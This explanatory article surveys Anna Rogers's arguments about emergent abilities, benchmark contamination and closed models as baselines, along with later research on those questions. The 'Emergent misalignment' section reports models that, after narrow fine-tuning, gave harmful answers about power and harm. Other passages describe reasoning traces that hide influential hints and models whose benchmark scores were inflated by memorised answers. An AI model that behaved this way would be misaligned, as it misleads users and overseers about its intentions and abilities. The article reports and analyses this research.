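# Anna Rogers on Emergent Properties, Benchmarks and Closed Language Models: Her Claims and the Later Evidence

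## Rogers's claims and how her position developed, 2023 to 2026

Anna Rogers is an associate professor at the IT University of Copenhagen who works in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. She studies how language models work internally, how researchers test them, and how the field reviews its papers. In 2020 she and two colleagues surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In later experiments, she found that models of the same family often relied on accidental word patterns in their training data where a human reader would rely on comprehension. She was one of three programme chairs of the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. On her Bluesky profile, Rogers (2025) lists herself as co-editor-in-chief of ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review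 system shared by the association's conferences.

In 2023 and 2024 Rogers argued that nobody had shown that large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have "emergent properties". The term is disputed, and she took it to mean abilities nobody had trained the models for. She also argued that the models' scores on standard tests were suspect because the test questions might have been in the training text, and that researchers publishing papers should not have to compare their work with commercial models whose makers disclose almost nothing. All three arguments depend on knowing what a model was trained on, and outsiders could not find this out for the best-known models.

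### Training, prompting and testing

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program gives the model text with a piece missing, usually the next word or word fragment (a token). The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the program adjusts the weights to make the right one slightly more likely. After billions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text. In *Mind your Language (Model)*, Luccioni and Rogers (2023) proposed three requirements for calling a model an LLM: it generates text from the context it receives, it was trained on a large body of text (they suggest at least a billion tokens), and it can be adapted to many tasks. The size requirement applies to the training text, not the number of weights, so BERT qualifies with 3.3 billion tokens. The older word2vec does not, because it represents each word the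 same way in every sentence.

People adapt an LLM to a task in two main ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on data for that task, which changes its weights. In prompting, the user describes the task in the input and the model continues from there, with its weights unchanged. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of worked examples to the input, and researchers call the model's use of them in-context learning. A few-shot score is supposed to come from a model that hasn't been trained on the task, so it matters a lot whether the task appeared in the original training text.

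To compare models, researchers run them on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A paper that proposes a new method usually reports its score beside that of a baseline, an existing system the method is meant to improve on. If a model's training data included the test items or close variants of them, the benchmark is contaminated, and the score partly reflects memorization. Whether outsiders can check for contamination depends on what the developer has released. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, can be used only through the company's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its training data may still be secret. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code.

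### From an essay to a conference paper

In April 2023, weeks after the launch of GPT-4, Rogers (2023) published the essay *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. She addressed it to junior researchers who feared that their work would look irrelevant without a comparison to the newest commercial model. Nine colleagues, including Luccioni, gave her help and feedback. She proposed that reviewers and conference chairs should not require a baseline unless it was both open and reasonably reproducible. "Open" meant that people could download the model, run it offline and share it, and that the developer documented the training data of each version. BLOOM, a multilingual model, counted as "reasonably reproducible" because its makers had published its code and documented its data, even though rebuilding it would take a supercomputer. Rogers was a chair of the 2023 ACL conference, but its review policy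 did not cover the question because the problem had become apparent only after the submission deadline, so she asked later chairs to take it up.

The essay claims less than a reader might assume. Rogers called independent analysis of commercial systems "strictly necessary", and she accepted GPT-4's results as proof that a certain level of performance was possible. She did not predict that models would stop improving. The closest she came to a forecast was that once researchers had run a new benchmark through a company's service, the company's next model would probably ace it, for the wrong reasons. High scores on later models therefore do not refute the essay by themselves, and evidence against it would have to show where the scores came from.

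Four months later, Rogers broadened her argument in a paper with Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models. They first posted it on 14 August 2023 as *Mind your Language (Model)*, and it is now titled *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023). The August version examined four common claims about LLMs and was sharpest on emergent properties. Even for models whose developers had described the training data in outline, such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, Rogers and Luccioni called such properties "only a hypothesis (if not wishful thinking)". They also cited findings they saw as evidence against the hypothesis, including a report that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better on older reasoning benchmarks than on newly released ones.

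Rogers presented this material at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen on 23 November 2023. Her slides, *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties* (Rogers, 2023), polled the audience before setting out her own view. She closed by saying that research may rest on hypotheses and assumptions as long as researchers state them as such. The talk's abstract gives the plainest summary of her position. In it, she argued that if emergent properties are a kind of generalization beyond the training data, nobody had established that any exist, and nobody yet had the methodology to do so. Because this claim is about evidence, it could be true even if the models did have such properties, and refuting it would require a method as well as an impressive model. She spoke on the subject again in April 2024.

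Her tone varied with the audience. In a summary that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in December 2023, Luccioni and Rogers called many of the models' celebrated abilities "overblown or untrue", which was blunter than their wording in the paper.

The revised paper moved in the opposite direction. It dates from 1 June 2024 and appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with the order of the names reversed and a new title. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, now wrote for machine learning researchers in general, where the August text had spoken to the NLP community, and they examined five claims:

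- LLMs are robust, meaning that they keep working on inputs unlike their training data, where the rule-based programs of earlier decades broke down.
- LLMs are the state of the art, and so the best available method across the field's benchmarks.
- Scale is what makes LLMs good, so that their size and the amount of their training data account for most of their success.
- LLMs are a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for inventions such as electricity that find uses throughout an economy.
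- LLMs have emergent properties, which in the sense that most concerned the two authors are abilities that appear without explicit training.

The claim about general-purpose technology is the new one; in August 2023 the idea took up one line in a footnote. Rogers and Luccioni argue that each of the five claims has caveats that the people repeating it seldom mention, hence the "long tail of footnotes" in the new title. They do not say that any of the five is completely false. A result showing that a claim is broadly right therefore does not automatically answer them, because the caveat may still hold.

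Other changes are smaller but go in the same direction. In the conclusion of the August text, Luccioni and Rogers wrote of "knowledge gaps and misconceptions". In 2024 they replaced "misconceptions" with claims to take "with a grain of salt", and added an impact statement saying that they did not mean to criticize a whole technology or research direction. They kept their advice against closed baselines but qualified it. They noted that models can be open in code, weights, licence or training data, and that how much each matters depends on the research question. Mistral, an open-weight model from the French company of the same name, has a better-documented architecture than GPT-4, but little is public about its training data. They advised researchers to use the most transparent option available. This standard is looser than the one in the April 2023 essay, which counted any model with undocumented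 training data as closed.

The recommendations on testing also grew. Rogers and Luccioni now asked for incentives to reproduce published results and report negative ones, and for more work on construct validity, that is, on whether a test measures the ability it is named after. They softened their verdict on the field's claims but kept their central doubt about emergence. Both versions list whether LLMs have any emergent properties at all as an open question, in the same words, and both call for a way to link a model's outputs to the training documents behind them.

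The risks of AI are outside the paper's stated scope, but they appear in Rogers's Copenhagen talk. One slide concerned emergent properties in the "x-risk narrative", the view that AI might destroy humanity. Rogers wrote in the talk's abstract that the popular story sometimes treats these properties as "dangerous enough to be considered existential risk to mankind". She distrusted that story and doubted that emergence had been demonstrated, but she did not estimate the danger or claim that AI is safe.

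### Work since 2024

After the ICML paper, Rogers turned to "intelligence", a related term that researchers use even more freely. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), she and her co-authors asked researchers what they mean by intelligence and whether current systems have it. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they collected 303 complete responses from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields, and 86 partial ones, through social media, mailing lists and their own contacts. Many of the people who didn't finish stopped just after the background questions, when the questions about intelligence began.

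Respondents chose from a list of criteria for intelligence, each with a short definition, and the analysis used ten of them. About 86% picked generalization, defined as handling new types of data and situations, while adaptability and reasoning were each picked by about 83%. Choices differed little between fields, occupations or career stages. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, 29% agreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent. Only 16.2% counted building intelligent systems among their research goals, and this group was more likely to call today's systems intelligent. Rogers highlighted this association in a June 2025 post, but the survey cannot show what causes it. People may go into the work because the systems impress them, or doing the work may make them think more highly of the systems.

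The survey gives a limited picture of the profession because people chose whether to answer, and 240 respondents worked or studied in academia compared with 59 in industry. Their answers concerned the systems of late 2024. They were also less dismissive than the headline figure suggests, since only 54% said that current systems lack generalization, the criterion most of them had called important. A poll of opinions cannot establish what the models can do. It bears on Rogers's earlier argument mainly by showing that many researchers shared the scepticism she voiced in 2023, and that respondents gave the most weight to generalization, which she had said nobody could yet separate from memory of the training data.

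Her technical work has repeatedly dealt with that separation. In 2023 she helped build a search engine for ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte text collection used to train BLOOM, so that researchers could check whether the data contained a given passage. This is a simple form of data attribution, which links a model's output to the training documents that contributed to it. Search finds exact and near matches, but it cannot measure how much a document contributed to an answer that does not resemble any particular document.

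Another approach is to control the training text from the start. In 2025 Rogers, Max Müller-Eberstein and Rob van der Goot released DECAF, a tool for filtering text by its grammatical features before training a model on what remains. If the model can handle a construction that researchers removed from its training text, it can't be relying on memory of that construction. They demonstrated the tool on a corpus of 115 million words, to which they added 28 layers of linguistic annotation. That corpus is far smaller than the 780 billion tokens used to train PaLM, and results from small models trained this way may not carry over to large ones.

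The same year, she and Chrisanna Cornish tested whether a model's written reasoning reliably shows how it reached an answer. They gave DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, 445 logic puzzles, some with hints. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but mentioned fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Yet it rechecked its answers less often when it had a helpful hint, so its written reasoning left out something that had affected the process. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn from a model's explanation whether it worked out an answer or recalled it.

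By 2026 Rogers was also using LLMs as research tools. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026), which she co-authored, presents a platform for conducting social science interviews. A researcher writes the main questions, which the system can ask word for word, and an LLM composes follow-up questions from the respondent's answers. Other LLM components check whether the respondent has already answered a question or refused to, and rephrase questions to fit the conversation. The platform can call a commercial service, but its developers designed it chiefly for models that researchers run on their own machines, for confidentiality and reproducibility. They write that most existing tools depend on proprietary models that researchers do not control.

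In a pilot study, 40 university students were interviewed by either a trained human or the platform, and knew which. The two groups' answers were equally relevant, at 4.9 out of 5. Answers to the human interviewers were slightly more specific, at 3.8 against 3.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Gårdhus and colleagues call the results preliminary and say they by no means show that the system can replace expert interviewers.

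The pilot used a version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, part of a family that Rogers and Luccioni had described in 2024 as opaque about its training data. The model would not have met the April 2023 definition of "open". Using it to interview students did not contradict that definition, which covered only the baselines a reviewer may demand, but the choice fits the looser 2024 standard better.

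In 2026 Rogers was still raising the reproducibility objection to proprietary models that she had made in 2023. On benchmarks, Højer and colleagues likewise wrote in 2025 that the field lacked solid methods for testing loosely defined abilities such as reasoning. Her choice of projects is weak evidence of what she now thinks about emergent properties, because building an interview tool on an LLM requires only that the model generate sensible questions. Rogers had also accepted in the 2023 essay that prompting even a closed model might be enough for engineering, where one "just" needs something that works.

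## Whether language models have emergent properties

### The case for emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues made the best-known case for emergence in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a year before Rogers's criticism. They defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They gathered published results in which models scored no better than chance below a certain size and well above chance beyond it. GPT-3, for example, got almost nothing right on a set of two- and three-digit arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

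Their most telling example is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. With one worked example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model. But Google later scaled PaLM to 540 billion parameters without such a redesign, and it beat chance.

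In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei later listed 67 tasks from BIG-Bench (a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 benchmarks), 51 MMLU subjects, seven other tasks, and 12 prompting and training methods that help only sufficiently large models. The total is mostly a count of test sets, with high school macroeconomics and microeconomics counted as two abilities. Even so, a flaw in one or two tests could not explain a pattern this common, so a critic needs an objection that applies to most of them.

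### What "emergent" means

Rogers and Luccioni found that researchers used the word "emergent" in at least four ways, and they divided one of those into two.

Some researchers call a property emergent when the model learned it from its training data. Rogers and Luccioni reply that successful training is supposed to do this, and that "learned" would be a clearer word.

They object to Wei's definition by size on the grounds that other researchers have got small models to do well on such tasks, although they concede that those models had a lot of extra help. Their more serious objection is contamination. If a small and a large model were both trained on text resembling the test, the large one would do better simply because it has more capacity to learn.

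Other researchers call an ability emergent only if it appears suddenly and at an unpredictable model size. Rogers and Luccioni point to the choice of scoring rule and the small number of model sizes tested as possible explanations for the sudden jump. They expect that testing more models between the usual sizes of 13 billion, 70 billion and 150 billion parameters would show gradual improvement.

That leaves abilities the model was "not explicitly trained for", which can mean two things. The first is that the developers may not have known the relevant text was in their data. In that case, Rogers and Luccioni write, training an LLM is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web. For example, ChatGPT can produce plausible (though often illegal) chess moves, which is unsurprising because the web contains many chess transcripts.

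A property could also be called emergent if the model displays it without having seen any relevant text in training. Only this definition would make emergence a striking finding, because the ability would have to come from something other than the data. To establish it, a researcher would have to show that nothing in the training text could have been the basis for the model's output. Rogers and Luccioni found no evidence of emergence in this sense, and no method of getting such evidence, even for open models.

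Rogers and Luccioni also considered emergence in the sense used by philosophers of science. A tornado, for example, consists of dust and debris but behaves unlike either, and one can study it without particle physics. They accept that LLMs are emergent in this sense, since nobody can yet explain what a model encodes by looking at its weights, but the same is true of a small network that sorts reviews into positive and negative.

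### The argument over metrics

Their objection to sudden jumps is based on *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring rule often creates the jump. If the answer to a sum has five digits and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵.

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
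|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The model's per-digit accuracy rises in every row of the table, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for two rows and then rises sharply. A small test hides the early progress altogether. At a per-digit accuracy of 0.2, the model gets about three whole answers right in 10,000, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions.

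Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge that the digits of a real model's answer are not independent, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves. They tested it on four sizes of GPT-3. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but generated many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which both give a question one point or none. Schaeffer's team also chose metrics that produced similar jumps in image models, including a network with a single hidden layer.

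Wei and his colleagues had anticipated part of this when they found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models were already assigning more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a 2023 reply to critics, Wei argued that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He added that some tasks, including transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, still show a sharp bend under softer metrics.

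Rogers and Luccioni answered that this leaves open whether the jump is special to LLMs or just a property of the metric, since a very simple network can show one too. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model for arithmetic needs the exact-match score, so a sudden rise in it matters whatever the cause. But the rise is poor evidence that anything sudden happened inside the model.

The two sides also disagreed about prediction. Wei noted that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, while other results could not be predicted even from models trained with half as much. Rogers and Luccioni thought the comparison unfair, because OpenAI knew its target in advance and had designed the training to be predictable. Their objection weakens Wei's contrast, but his practical worry remains, because a forecast that works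 only for tests chosen beforehand does not help with an ability nobody thought to test.

### In-context learning as an explanation

Rogers and Luccioni cited one study as direct evidence against emergence. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) tested what models can do without worked examples in the prompt. The 2023 version that Rogers and Luccioni cited covered 18 models, and the published version covers 20 models and 22 tasks. The central test used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 before any instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses.

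This model did no better than guessing on nine of the 22 tasks. It beat chance on nine more, but by an amount predictable from the smaller versions. Of the remaining four, two showed gains of less than five percentage points. The other two tested grammar with nonsense words and knowledge about Hinduism, neither of which requires reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language.

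They then argued that instruction tuning works by triggering the same mechanism. They compared a small instruction-tuned model, given no examples in its prompt, with a larger untuned model that was given examples. The two succeeded on mostly the same tasks and differed clearly on only five of 21. That fits their theory, but the tasks both models succeeded on may just have been the easier ones.

The explanation also requires that in-context learning not be emergent itself. Lu and colleagues say it is not, because smaller models show it weakly, so its growth is predictable. But GPT-3's few-shot performance is the standard example of a property nobody trained for or expected, and Rogers and Luccioni quote it as such. They argue that in-context learning also depends on the training data, and cite experiments suggesting that it arises only in models trained on sequences structured like the ones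 used to test it.

Whether Social IQA, one of the nine "predictable" tasks, counts as emergent depends on the definition. Its questions are about why people behave as they do in everyday situations. Lu and colleagues judged that memorization could solve none of the 50 questions they examined, yet GPT-3 beat chance without being given examples. Social IQA does not meet Wei's definition of emergence because smaller models also made progress, but it may still require an ability the model was not explicitly trained for. Lu and colleagues also extended their conclusion to GPT-4, which they had not tested.

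### Thresholds and forecasts

The strongest later evidence for emergence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024). *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compares models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, rather than by size. The team trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 test sets, whatever their size.

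On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in both languages), the models scored no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous metrics, including the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the turning point remained. One of these metrics, the Brier score, began to improve earlier, but they argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the answers were getting better.

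For those two exams, this result is good evidence against the claim that emergence is only an artefact of scoring. It supports a version of Wei's definition that uses loss instead of size. It also supports part of Rogers and Luccioni's objection, since a smaller model can reach the same threshold with enough training. The result has no bearing on the no-exposure definition, because a model reaches a lower loss by learning more from its data.

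Architecture can also impose a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind current LLMs, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. This is a clear counterexample to the view that all emergence is a mirage, but a limit on one artificial problem does not show how many of Wei's 137 cases have the same cause.

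As of 2026, researchers had not settled whether language models have emergent properties. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes emergent abilities as hard to predict from smaller models. It also discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under all-or-nothing scoring but improves steadily under finer scoring. Other researchers have tried to forecast reasoning performance from small models, as in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces emergent abilities as a real phenomenon but adds that their suddenness is disputed.

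### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 the word "emergent" acquired another use. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws, and the models then gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes the work, saying that the questions concerned power, harm and social views, and that a model could still refuse directly harmful requests while misbehaving more broadly. Later experiments produced the same effect in three families of open-weight models by fine-tuning them on narrow datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports.

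Nobody had trained these models to misbehave in general, so the result meets the definition of emergence as "not explicitly trained for". It does not show that the behavior appears only above a certain model size. It also does not show that models can develop the behavior without exposure to examples of it, because their pretraining web text very likely included plenty of malicious writing, and fine-tuning may have made them draw on it.

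Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The finding does not identify any training documents, but it suggests that what the model had already learned affects where the misbehaviour appears. Emergent misalignment is a serious result because it surprised developers, but it is not evidence of abilities that come from outside the data.

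### Tracing abilities to the training data

Rogers and Luccioni somewhat overstated the gap when they wrote that the field lacked even a methodology for linking outputs to training data. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues had already estimated which training documents influenced the outputs of models with up to 50 billion parameters. Two studies went further within months after the ICML paper.

In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of fully open models, and its 207-billion-token training corpus. For each task, they collected pairs of related phrases from questions and answers, such as a phrase and its translation, and counted how often both appeared in the same training document. They then checked whether the models gave higher probability to pairs that were more common in the data. They treated a strong correlation as memorization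 and a weak one as generalization.

Memorization was strongest for trivia questions and grew with model size, but it was statistically insignificant for translation. On translation, MMLU and school mathematics, larger models improved mainly by what Wang and colleagues call generalization. That label covers anything not captured by their phrase counts, including kinds of memorization they did not measure. The mathematics result is also weak, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, and for part of the analysis the researchers had to score how closely the models' working resembled the correct working.

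Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, came closer to what Rogers had asked for. They used influence functions to estimate how much a document raised or lowered the probability of an answer. Measuring this exactly would mean removing the document and retraining the model, which would take far too much computation. To check the method, they removed highly ranked documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

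They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For simple mathematics problems, the answer almost never appeared in those documents, even when it was somewhere in the sample. The influential documents often showed the procedure, such as a formula or computer code for calculating a slope. In three of four comparisons, documents that helped with one problem also tended to help with others of the same type.

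This is good evidence that the models were not simply retrieving memorized answers. It also shows that the training data contained relevant text and that the models used it, which counts against emergence without exposure to such text. The evidence covers only a sample of the pretraining data and only easy problems, which the models already solved at least 80% of the time.

Simpler tools have also become easier to use. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace for its fully open models. It finds training passages that match a model's output word for word. Like the ROOTS search engine, it can reveal copying but cannot trace a method that a model learned from differently worded documents.

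### Whether any result could count

The no-exposure definition is impossible to meet if read strictly. An untrained model can do nothing useful, so almost anything it later does has some basis in its training text. A mathematician's original theorem would fail the same test, because it builds on mathematics the mathematician has read. Rogers is right on this reading that nobody has demonstrated an emergent property, but we learn very little about LLMs from that.

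Looser readings can be tested. The weakest requires that the test questions be absent from the training data. Wang and colleagues checked for this by searching for long matching word sequences, though Ruis and colleagues note that such searches can miss rephrased test questions, which can still affect scores. A stricter reading would also require that the training data contain no demonstrations of the task. The models that had read how to calculate slopes would not meet this requirement. Researchers could meet it by filtering out every such demonstration before training, as Rogers's DECAF tool does for grammatical constructions in a small corpus. AI solutions to long-open mathematical problems meet the weaker requirement because there was no finished proof to copy. They may not meet the stricter one, since the techniques may have been in the training data.

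A scale would work better than a yes-or-no definition of emergence. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in LLMs, found no clear boundary between memorizing and generalizing. Repeating a fact requires no generalization, imitating an author's style requires some, and writing an original story requires a lot. Rogers and Luccioni accept that LLMs can generalize within areas their training data cover well, and give fluent syntax as an example. Wei and his colleagues claimed only that few-shot tasks were "not explicitly included in pre-training", so the training data could still contain plenty of related text. The two sides disagree more about whether to call these abilities emergent than about what the models can do.

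Between 2023 and 2024, the share of papers claiming emergent behaviour fell, at least among those that also claimed state-of-the-art results. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) reports this finding from a review of more than 2,000 papers citing the reports on GPT-3 or GPT-4. De Wynter used a version of GPT-4 to label what each paper claimed. Hand checks put its accuracy at about 92% on average, with wide variation between labels. The sample ends on 10 June 2024, nine days after the date on Rogers and Luccioni's revised paper, so it cannot show whether that version had any effect. Authors did not necessarily become more cautious about what LLMs can do, since de Wynter also found a 15% rise in claims that the models can reason over the same period.

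## Benchmark contamination and closed models as baselines

Rogers's doubts about benchmark scores and her objection to closed baselines both come from the problem that a model may have seen the test questions in training. Suppose a new method scores 70% on a benchmark and a closed model scores 80%. The closed model may be better, or its training data may have contained some of the questions. If it saw a third of them and gets all of those right, it needs only 70% on the rest to score 80% overall, which makes it no better than the new method. Someone with access to the training data can try to find out which explanation is right. Only the company has that access to a closed model's data, so outsiders can't tell whether the higher score reflects a better model.

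### Rogers's evidence

By 2024 several studies had found widely used test sets in text collections used to train LLMs. Rogers and Luccioni cited three of them, along with the LM Contamination Index, a collaborative list that then had 375 entries. OpenAI had described how hard it was to keep test questions out of GPT-3's training data. In her 2023 essay, Rogers also noted that OpenAI was inconsistent in reporting GPT-4's results. It left out BIG-Bench because of contamination but published results on a graduate admissions writing exam that it said was 100% contaminated.

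Her other evidence is weaker. ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored higher on older benchmarks than on newer ones, but people often make new benchmarks harder because models have mastered the old ones.

The dispute over the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, is also an imperfect example of contamination. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated exam. Rogers and Luccioni cite a critique by Eric Martínez, who questioned the evaluation and raised the possibility of contamination. His main complaint was that the comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it, which inflated GPT-4's rank. That complaint doesn't depend on whether GPT-4 had already seen the questions.

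Rogers and Luccioni argued that a newly written test question might still closely resemble something in the training data, and that researchers could detect little beyond exact matches. They cited a study of three popular question-answering benchmarks, in which about 30% of test questions had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets, which are much smaller than a language model's. They also pointed to a 2023 study in which researchers wrote new tests of whether GPT-4 could reason about other people's beliefs, and checked them against the web. They concluded that GPT-4 had "a very advanced theory of mind", but researchers in at least two later studies concluded the opposite. The disagreement is a good reason to distrust results from a handful of newly written examples, but it does not show that GPT-4 had seen similar ones.

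### Detecting contamination

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions, but this misses reworded or translated ones, and outsiders cannot do it for a closed model. They can search the web instead, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) suggests that this misses a lot. The paper compared web searches with tests of how six models behaved on MMLU, the 57-subject exam. For science and technology subjects, the behavioural tests gave a memorization estimate about 38 percentage points higher than the searches did, though some of that gap may come from false positives in the behavioural tests.

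One test for contamination hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Nobody can deduce the exact wording of a wrong answer, so a match is strong evidence that the model memorized the question. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. The test misses models that have learned an answer but cannot recite the question. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) instead proposes giving a model the same problem in separate sessions and treating identical answers as a sign of memorization. But a simple bug with one sensible fix could also produce identical answers.

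A third approach is to write a parallel test, as Hugh Zhang and colleagues did in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Their GSM1k contained more than 1,000 new problems of similar style and difficulty. Several model families, including the open-weight Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Contamination was therefore a real problem, but it did not explain the best scores and was not worst in closed models. A parallel test is less reliable if its difficulty differs from the original's, and it cannot detect training on problems that resemble both sets.

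The cleanest way to measure the effect of contamination is to add test questions to the training data deliberately. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of fully open models on the same text, but added planted material, including test questions, for one model in each pair. (This is a different Wei from the one who wrote about emergence.) The main models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The researchers first removed 7,540 documents that already matched the planted text. For most tests, they then randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

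In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single planted copy of a question raised accuracy on three tests, one of trivia and two of everyday common sense. The models gained little or nothing on other questions from the same tests. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, they did worse on planted questions in an unfamiliar format than on questions they had never seen. A model trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions failed to answer the originals. This result counts somewhat against Rogers's worry about near copies, at least for small models, although paraphrased biographies helped the models recall personal details.

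The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, and models forgot questions that appeared only in the first quarter of training. But larger models memorized questions from fewer copies. Commercial models are larger, which should increase memorization, and are trained on far more text, which should reduce it. The Hubble results do not show which effect is stronger. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) also found a measurable effect from one copy of a test set, but its largest model had only 344 million parameters. Planting test questions in training data shows how contamination can affect a score, but not what other models' training data contains.

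### Contaminated coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented recent case of contamination. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The original fixes are public. *Cross-Context Verification* reports that Liang and colleagues found in 2025 that models could name the relevant file up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for material outside the benchmark.

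On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is a sixth of the benchmark. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

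The second reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task, for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced exact details of some fixes or task descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter missing from the task description, and the model's written reasoning roughly identified the release that had introduced that parameter.

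The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to discredit a test on which its rivals looked good. But OpenAI's evidence also points to contamination in its own model. A bigger weakness is that the company did not estimate how many points contamination added to scores. It also could not search its competitors' training data, so it could only query their models as any outsider would.

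Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to an estimate. They disguised the projects by rewording the reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. The success rates of four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. On tasks newer than the models, the same disguise did not lower the success rate, although the models needed more steps. This is good evidence that familiarity inflated the scores on older tasks, but it is less clear whether the models had memorised the solutions or just knew the projects well. A programmer who knows a project well would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it, and we would not call that knowledge cheating. If the newer tasks came from less famous projects, the models would have known less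 about those projects to begin with, so the disguise would have had less effect.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found much less contamination there. On the benchmark's 731 public tasks, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A test with little contamination can therefore still give unreliable scores.

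### Training on what users type

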